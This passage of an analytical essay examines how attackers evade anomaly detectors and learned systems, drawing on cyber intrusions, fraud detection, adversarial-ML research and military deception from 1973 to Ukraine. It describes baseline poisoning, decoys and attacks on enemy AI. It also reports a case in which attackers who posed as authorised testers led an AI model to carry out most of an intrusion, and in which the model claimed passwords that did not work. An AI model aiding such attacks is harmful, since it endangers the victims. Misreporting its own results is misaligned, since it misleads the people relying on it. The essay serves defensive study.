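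The agencies also reported that the intruders studied how each organisation's staff behaved, and in some cases may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours to prevent alerts. The intruders still had to do some unusual things to achieve their goals, such as copying the file that holds a network's password data. In one case they probably took it from three servers over four years. A detector is more likely to catch this copying than the logins, but only if it keeps records for long enough and administrators rarely make such copies for legitimate reasons, such as backups.

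The agencies' report draws on investigations at organisations that already knew about the intrusion, so it contains little about how the group was first discovered. At least one victim, a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned of the intrusion when the FBI telephoned in November 2023. The intruders had been in its network for more than 300 days.

### Payment fraud and late labels

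A bank usually learns that a payment was fraudulent when the customer complains, days or weeks later. Suppose customers take 30 days to report a fraud, and the bank retrains its detector every week on the assumption that unreported payments are legitimate. Each fraudulent payment then serves as an example of normal behaviour in at least four rounds of retraining. The bank could leave payments out of training until customers have had time to report fraud. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that payment companies commonly allow 120 days or more when evaluating fraud models. But a detector trained only on data that old would not reflect the last four months of changes in how customers and fraudsters behave.

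In the meantime, the bank can watch for changes in the payments themselves, such as their size or timing. Fraudsters counter this by making their payments statistically similar to legitimate ones. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tested several such checks on about 590,000 transactions, with artificial changes added. The checks detected every change that altered the payments' features. They couldn't detect changes that altered only which payments were fraudulent, because the features stayed the same. The experiment doesn't show how closely real fraudsters manage to copy their victims.

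### A case where anomaly detection worked

When the price of bitcoin soared in late 2017, criminals began using Google's cloud computers to mine it without paying. Some used stolen credit cards and others took over customers' accounts. Google hadn't predicted this, but Bursztein reports that the company's anomaly detector detected the mining, because a machine that starts mining uses its processor very differently from before. Google used these signals to limit the abuse and warn customers whose machines had been hijacked.

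The miners could not easily disguise their activity, because mining earns money in proportion to the computing it uses. A miner who cut back far enough to look normal would have earned very little. Volt Typhoon could wait for years because access was valuable to it even when unused. Anomaly detectors seem most useful against attackers whose profits depend on doing something abnormal at scale.

### Why operators used so little anomaly detection

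In their 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, even though researchers had studied them extensively. They argued that machine learning is much better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding meaningful exceptions to them. Poor suggestions from a shop's recommendation system do little harm, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and false alarms are plentiful because attacks are rare. Traffic also varies so much, even on a single network, that harmless oddities are common. A detector that reports only that something is unusual leaves the operator to work out whether it matters.

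They thought researchers should deal with these everyday problems before worrying about deliberate deception by attackers who exploit the details of a learning algorithm, since such attacks take a lot of effort and skill. The SolarWinds case partly supports this view, because FireEye discovered the intrusion when its staff followed up an alert that had seemed probably harmless. But Volt Typhoon's working hours suggest that some intruders plan around anomaly detection without needing to know anything about the algorithm.

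### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that criminals use the attack methods common in the research literature. In a public database of AI incidents, they found no case of an attacker using gradients to fool a model. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Some of the rest used decades-old tricks that still worked.

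This sample can't settle the question, because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If an attacker had used gradients well, the detector would have accepted the page with high confidence and nobody would have reviewed it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still says there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new search.

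Simple methods can also be efficient. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible without seeing inside it. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was also the first to finish. Research papers rarely measure this kind of skill. Apruzzese and colleagues found that, of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money and none counted people's time.

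Attackers who don't compute gradients may still adapt to a defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep whichever version does best. Criminals can also pay for similar help. Bursztein describes underground services that test malicious files against all the major antivirus programs, and others that disguise files and guarantee that they will go undetected. An adaptive test that uses gradients may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for a patient criminal, though it probably overstates how quickly one would succeed.

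Many attackers avoid the model by using another sender's good reputation. IRONSCALES's *Best of the Worst*, an email security vendor's review of two weeks of phishing attacks, found criminals sending messages through legitimate services such as Amazon's. The messages passed the usual authentication checks because they came from an authorised sender.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that every type of attack it considered could apply to some real system, but that researchers often assume the attacker has information that would rarely be available. Large companies also make information harder for attackers to get. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers that mix learned models with other methods. The first layers block mass attempts, and the response isn't immediate,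 so a spammer can't easily tell which layer caught a message.

### Whether AI agents have made sophisticated attacks cheap

Attackers have preferred simple methods partly because skilled people are expensive, and AI agents can now do much of their work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made only a handful of decisions in each attack. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by pretending to be a security company doing authorised tests.

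The attackers in that case aimed their deception more at the model than at the victims' detectors. They mostly used standard, freely available hacking tools, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Anthropic discovered the campaign by noticing suspicious activity on its own service. No model provider would see such activity if an attacker ran an open model on private computers.

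The same month, Google described experimental malware that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus programs wouldn't recognise it. Google had no evidence that this program had compromised anyone. These two reports show AI making ordinary attacks easier and beginning to automate their disguise, but neither describes an agent that slowly shaped a detector's baseline. Models have become much more capable since then, so the reports are a poor guide to what attackers could do now.

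AI may remove most of the human labor from slow attacks. Moving a baseline by small steps for six weeks, or learning when a company's staff log in, used to take a skilled person's time for each target. An agent could do it in hundreds of networks at once, so slow attacks that were worthwhile only against a uranium plant or a government agency might become worthwhile against much smaller targets. AI helps less with some other parts of an attack. Software can't replace a set of real centrifuges for rehearsing an attack, and a bank that blocks an account after five attempts blocks an AI agent as quickly as a person.

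## Deception in war and intelligence

Armies shaped what their enemies regarded as normal long before learning systems existed. One method, conditioning, is to repeat a threatening act harmlessly until the enemy stops reacting. For example, an army might hold an exercise near a border every autumn, then one year use it as cover for an attack.

Unlike the intruder at the chemical plant, the army doesn't have to change anything gradually. The twentieth build-up can look exactly like the first, but the watcher now interprets it differently. If an analyst starts with no idea how often build-ups lead to war and then sees 22 that don't, a standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives a 1 in 24 chance that the next one will. But the enemy chooses which build-up leads to war, and the formula assumes that this is left to chance.

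Conditioning can even use true statements. *Deception*, a talk Davis and Grabo prepared for a US military seminar in 1972, describes how the Soviet Union announced exercises in 1968 to cover its preparations for invading Czechoslovakia. Many American analysts believed the announcements because earlier ones had always been accurate. Some reviews written after the invasion still described the exercises as if they had taken place. Davis and Grabo, who worked on warning of attacks, point out that a government can't lie all the time if it wants people to believe its most important lies.

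### The Yom Kippur War

In 1967, Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. Reservists made up 80% of Israel's army, so it needed at least two days' warning of an attack to call them up. Military intelligence had promised five or six.

Egypt called up its reserves and released them about twenty times in the months before the war. In the spring of 1973, it also seemed to be preparing to attack across the Suez Canal. Israel's head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff put the army on alert for months, at a cost of millions of dollars. No attack came, which made Zeira look right and another expensive alert harder to justify.

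On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria's army was in position to attack and that he thought Egypt would join in. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, the heads of military intelligence dismissed this as too vague. One of their analysts concluded that war was coming, and his superior called him an alarmist. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, also doubted there would be a war, but he sent an extra tank brigade to the Golan.

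Egypt began another exercise along the canal on 1 October. Israeli intelligence took it for one of the army's annual exercises, as The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming* recounts. Zeira's deputy reminded Meir that military intelligence had been right in May. But Israeli aerial photographs now showed 850 Syrian tanks near the front, compared with 250 in the spring. By 5 October, five of military intelligence's six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. The politicians and generals didn't know this, because they saw only the agency's agreed estimate.

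The decisive warning came from Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and a spy for Israel. Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* says it reached Israel at 4 a.m. on 6 October, ten hours before the attack. Israel began calling up its reserves about five hours later, and the first reservists were just reaching their bases when the attack began. On the Golan, Syria attacked with 1,400 tanks against Israel's 177. Dayan's extra brigade had doubled the number of Israeli tanks there, and Brookings credits the brigade with saving the Israeli position. Along the canal, five Egyptian divisions faced 450 Israeli soldiers in 16 small forts.

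### How much conditioning explains

Conditioning was only one cause of the surprise, and historians disagree about how much it mattered. Brookings puts more weight on what Israelis called "the concept", the belief that the Arab states wouldn't start a war they were bound to lose. Part of this belief came from Marwan, who had reported that Sadat would not attack without long-range bombers and Scud missiles. An analyst who believed this could have dismissed an Egyptian build-up just as easily without having seen any earlier ones.

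Shalom (2024) notes that discussions of this preconception have usually stressed its military side, Egypt's fear of a crushing defeat. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) argues that Israel's generals and politicians were as much to blame as its intelligence officers, because they failed to see that Sadat's aim had changed. He wanted a war to break the deadlock, and he could break it without defeating Israel.

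Historians also disagree about whether the spring build-up was a bluff or a real plan that Egypt postponed. If the plan was real, the conditioning was partly accidental. Marwan's loyalty is also disputed. Many Egyptians regard him as a double agent, but Brookings, like most experts, thinks he really was spying for Israel. If he was a double agent, Egypt controlled the source Israel trusted most to check its other information.

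These causes probably reinforced one another. The concept made it easier to believe that the October build-up was an exercise, and the spring alert made a mistaken call-up seem more costly. A single case can't show whether Israel would have reacted in time if either had been absent.

### Russia's two build-ups

Russia's preparations for invading Ukraine followed a similar pattern, but this time some observers weren't fooled. In the spring of 2021, Russia massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine, called it an exercise, and withdrew many of them while leaving much of their equipment behind. It began another build-up that autumn. In mid-February 2022, it announced that some units were going home, and invaded nine days later.

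The United States and Britain had warned publicly that Russia was likely to invade Ukraine. French intelligence had not expected an invasion, and the head of France's armed forces later explained that his services thought conquering Ukraine would be too damaging to Russia. Israel had reasoned similarly in 1973. Both countries made a reasonable judgement of the harm a war would do to the attacker, but wrongly concluded that it would prevent an attack.

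American officials had information about Russia's plans as well as its troops. They also reported that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border, which an army is less likely to do for a routine exercise. Such evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on what happened after earlier build-ups. But it wasn't conclusive, because a government could also move blood supplies to make a bluff convincing.

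### Whaley's battles

The best-known attempt to measure the value of deception is by Barton Whaley, who studied 168 battles in 17 wars between 1914 and 1968. The CIA journal that printed Davis and Grabo's talk summarised his results:

| | 50 battles with intense surprise | 50 battles without surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker did far better than planned | 17 | 1 |
| Attacker was defeated | 1 | 30 |

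Whaley found that deception was a main or significant cause of about 50 (82%) of the 61 strategic surprises he counted. Secrecy alone could explain only four. He estimated that planning a deception made an attacker eight times as likely to achieve surprise.

The 82% is the share of surprises that involved deception, not the share of deceptions that produced surprise. If those 50 surprises came from 60 attempted deceptions, deception would be very reliable, but if they came from 500, it would have worked a tenth of the time. Whaley's eightfold estimate partly addresses this because he also counted battles without surprise. But he could count only battles that took place, and a commander who learns that the enemy has seen through a deception may call off the attack.

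Historians probably also look harder for deception when an attack has surprised its victim. Armies that plan deceptions well may also be better at fighting, which would explain some of their victories. Whaley's figures are good evidence that successful attackers often used deception, but weaker evidence of how much difference it made.

### When the watcher is a learned system

A learned warning system could have avoided some of the mistakes of 1973. Fear of embarrassment over another false alarm wouldn't have affected its output, and it could easily have compared the number of Syrian tanks in October with the number in May. But if its training data had contained twenty Egyptian call-ups, all correctly labelled as harmless, it would probably have classed the next one as harmless too, unless it had some measurement that distinguished an attack from an exercise. Even if it had raised an alarm,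 people would still have had to decide whether to pay for another mobilisation.

Conditioning works on such a system through its training data, but an enemy might also try to fool the system after it has been trained. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND asked whether an enemy could do this in a real war in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They imagined an army using AI to search for a valuable target with cameras, radar and intercepted radio messages, and tested ways to hide the target from each.

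Zhang and colleagues attached printed patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. Such patterns had reduced detection almost to zero when added digitally to test images, but the printed ones confused the models only when the drone was below about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. They estimate that hiding something from a surveillance aircraft at a realistic distance might take a pattern the size of a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle.

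They add that even if a pattern worked in 99% of video frames, the detector would still pick up the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But a pattern that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, so the gaps could be much longer.

The table shows their results for radar and sound. The radar score, out of 100, measures how well a model finds and identifies vehicles. The sound results are for a system that recognises speakers from recordings in Chinese.

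| System | Trick | Normal result | Result with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Reflector on each vehicle | 57 | 32 |
| Radar, retrained on reflectors | Reflector on each vehicle | 57 | 56 |
| Speaker recognition | Noise computed to fool an AI | 82% | 70% |
| Speaker recognition | Ordinary static | 82% | 56% |
| Speaker recognition | Lower sampling rate | 82% | 32% |

The radar reflectors stopped working once the defender had trained on them, and bright spots in a radar image attract attention anyway. With sound, the simple tricks worked better than the more sophisticated computed noise, but that noise had been designed to fool a different kind of system, one that transcribes speech. The noise was also much harder to distinguish from normal recordings than the simple tricks were, which would matter to a defender using an anomaly detector.

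Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US military than academic research suggests. An enemy needs a lot of information to design these attacks and can't control the camera's angle or distance, and cheaper methods often work better. A pattern that fools a camera doesn't affect radar. These are good reasons to doubt the threat from one type of attack, but they don't show that military AI is hard to fool, since ordinary static fooled a speaker recognition system.

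Keeping a model secret may not protect it much either. In a test on small photographs, an attacker who knew everything about a model reduced its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data still reduced it to 18%. More importantly, RAND's study left out decoys, which are meant to make a detector report something that isn't there.

### Geist's "fog of war machines"

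Edward Geist, also of RAND, thinks AI will favor the side that hides over the side that searches. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) predicted "fog of war machines", automated planners that would design decoys, false radio traffic and movements of real troops to confuse an enemy.

They argue that an army knows more about its own forces than the enemy does. It knows where they are and can measure how they look to every kind of sensor. It can build a model of itself, test thousands of deceptions against that model, and use the best. The enemy has to learn from what it can observe, some of which the army has staged. A detector of fakes needs genuine examples to learn from, and the army can spoil those by adding signs of fakery to its real signals, which leaves the enemy without a clean baseline.

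Deception may succeed by giving the enemy so many plausible pictures of the battlefield that they can't choose between them in time, even if they don't believe any particular one.

Geist developed the argument in a 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's 2025 review of the book, explains why Geist doesn't expect more sensors to solve the problem. Some of the data will be false, so the searching side needs a theory of which data to ignore. It can't get that theory from the data alone, because the data it would use to test the theory may be false too.

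Geist also argues that the computation becomes too difficult. If each of 40 vehicles may be real or a decoy, there are about a trillion combinations. When the evidence about each vehicle is independent, a computer can judge each one separately without searching the combinations. But if two sightings may be of the same truck, or if a convoy makes sense only when a nearby headquarters is real, the judgements depend on one another. Each new report can add more of these dependencies.

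Lin admires the book but qualifies this second argument in two ways. Results about computational difficulty usually concern the worst case, which a commander may never face. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and much quicker to calculate. An adversary might deliberately create hard cases, but would have to do so with real vehicles and decoys, in limited time. Better algorithms could further weaken the argument about computation, but they wouldn't help with false data that the enemy has made indistinguishable from the truth.

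### The case for more sensors

Others argue that sensors are now so cheap and varied that nobody can keep up a large deception for long. Lin cites several analysts who fear that AI combined with many kinds of sensor will make even mobile missiles and submarines easy to find.

Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, describe the many traces a military unit leaves. Vehicles produce dust, noise, heat and exhaust, and headquarters produce concentrated radio traffic. Civilians can follow artillery fire in Ukraine using a free NASA service that maps fires from space, and records from a fitness app once revealed the layout of American bases abroad. A decoy that only looks like a tank may fool a camera, but it won't leave fresh tracks or need fuel.

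Suppose a decoy has a one-in-five chance of fooling each of three sensors. If the sensors fail independently, it fools all three less than 1% of the time. Keeping up the deception for weeks is harder, because the deceiving army has to move the decoys, supply them with false traffic and avoid revealing mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend combining sensors, but warn that a simple majority vote isn't enough. They cite a 2018 accident, which involved no deception, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car had three types of sensor, but its software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and discarded her previous movements each time. By RAND's account, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a vote would have failed too.

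### Decoys and signatures in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers evidence for both views. Ryan and Singer report that Russia launches dozens of decoy drones almost every night to overwhelm Ukraine's air defences and hide which drones are the real threat. A decoy can be useful even if it fools the defender only briefly. If identifying a drone as a decoy takes two minutes and the drone will arrive in one, the defender has to treat it as real.

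Ukraine has also used deception. Before an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, its drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines. The loudspeakers played recorded voices to make it seem that soldiers were there when none were. Earlier that year, Ukraine assembled troops in its Sumy region, apparently to defend it, and then used them to invade Russia's Kursk region. It had also encouraged the belief that it was too weak for a large offensive.

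Ryan and Singer conclude that talk of a "transparent" battlefield is exaggerated, since armies still achieve surprise. They are right that armies can hide their intentions, but the Kursk attack is weaker evidence that armies can hide objects, because Ukraine didn't need to hide its troops, only to provide an innocent explanation for them. The same was true of Egypt in 1973, when Israel knew the size and organisation of Egypt's army and even had its plan of attack. More sensors would have given Israel a better count of Egypt's tanks, but they wouldn't have shown what Sadat had decided to do with them.

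### Chinese plans for deceiving AI

Chinese military writers treat an enemy's AI as a target. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, the armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, described three ways to attack it in May 2025:

- Corrupt its data, for instance with decoys or false training examples.
- Exploit weaknesses in its algorithms with specially designed inputs.
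- Use up or destroy its computing power, by flooding it with signals or striking its data centres.

Some of these methods are meant to fool several kinds of sensor at once. Coatings and transmitters can make one vehicle resemble another to radar and heat sensors, and can copy the other vehicle's engine vibration. One Chinese company sells inflatable decoys of radar vehicles with moving parts.

In an exercise at Zhurihe in Inner Mongolia, one side used AI to help aim its artillery and appeared to destroy the other side's guns, but many of the targets were decoys. Firing at them revealed the attackers' positions, and the attackers lost more than half of their firing units. False alarms in such a case do much more harm than wasting an analyst's time.

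This is evidence of what China's military wants to do, but not of how well it would work against a foreign army. The defending commander explained the trick afterwards, and exercises that make a new method look good are more likely to get publicity. Chinese writers also worry about their own side's dependence on AI. *PLA Daily* recommends including deception in simulations so that officers learn when to overrule a machine.

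### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the disagreement is about cost. Suppose an army puts out 100 decoy missile launchers at $10,000 each, or $1 million in all. If a small drone can fly close enough to expose each one for $500, the enemy can check them all for $50,000. If the enemy can find out only by firing a $100,000 missile at each, it must spend $10 million. Deception is worthwhile when a false signal is cheap and an independent check is expensive or slow. Cheap sensors help only if they lower the cost of a check that the deceiver can't also fake.

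The same comparison applies to conditioning. Egypt's exercises took resources, but they gave its army practice it needed anyway. Israel got much less out of an alert, and had to disrupt its economy whenever it called up large numbers of reservists. A less disruptive response would have made the conditioning less effective. Dayan's single brigade was such a response, since he could send it without believing that war was likely.

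The disagreement is also about independence. Suppose ten reports each favour "exercise" over "attack" by odds of 5 to 1. If the reports are independent, together they favour it by nearly 10 million to 1. If all ten come from a single performance that the enemy staged, they justify no more confidence than one report would, and perhaps none. A system that still treats them as independent will become almost certain that an attack is an exercise.

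Ryan and Singer quote a CIA maxim that deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels of information but, within limits, becomes more convincing as the deceiver controls more of them. Geist's argument is strongest where one adversary can influence every channel, as an army can in a remote area that only its forces occupy. If the adversary can't control some of the channels, the case for sensors is strongest. In 1962, the Soviet Union prevented any specific leak about the missiles it was shipping to Cuba, but it couldn't stop an American spy plane from photographing them once they were on the ground.

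The deceiver also has to know about a channel to control it, which is a reason to keep some sensors secret and to vary where and when they collect data, as the fuel depot varied its inspections. Neither Geist's argument nor the evidence from Ukraine shows how often a real adversary can control every important channel for months.

### From people to machines

Historical cases can suggest ways to attack a learned system, but they can't show how often those attacks would succeed. Israel's analysts had a theory about Sadat, superiors to please and a recent success to defend. A model trained on satellite images has none of these, although the people who choose its data and act on its alarms might. But unlike an analyst, a detector that only counts vehicles can't consider why an exercise is happening.

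The number of examples also differs greatly. A country may face only a few surprise attacks in a century, each with its own causes. A system that monitors ships or aircraft may see thousands of normal events a day, so an adversary might have to stage far more events to change what it learns. But the adversary could practise on a similar system, as the Go adversaries did, whereas Sadat couldn't rehearse against a copy of Israeli intelligence. A deception that works on one copy of a model will probably work on every other copy that receives the same data.

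Experiments could answer some of these questions. Defense One recommends that every major American exercise include both real and fake targets. An exercise would also test conditioning directly if the opposing force repeated a harmless manoeuvre for several months while the warning system retrained, then used the same manoeuvre to begin an attack.
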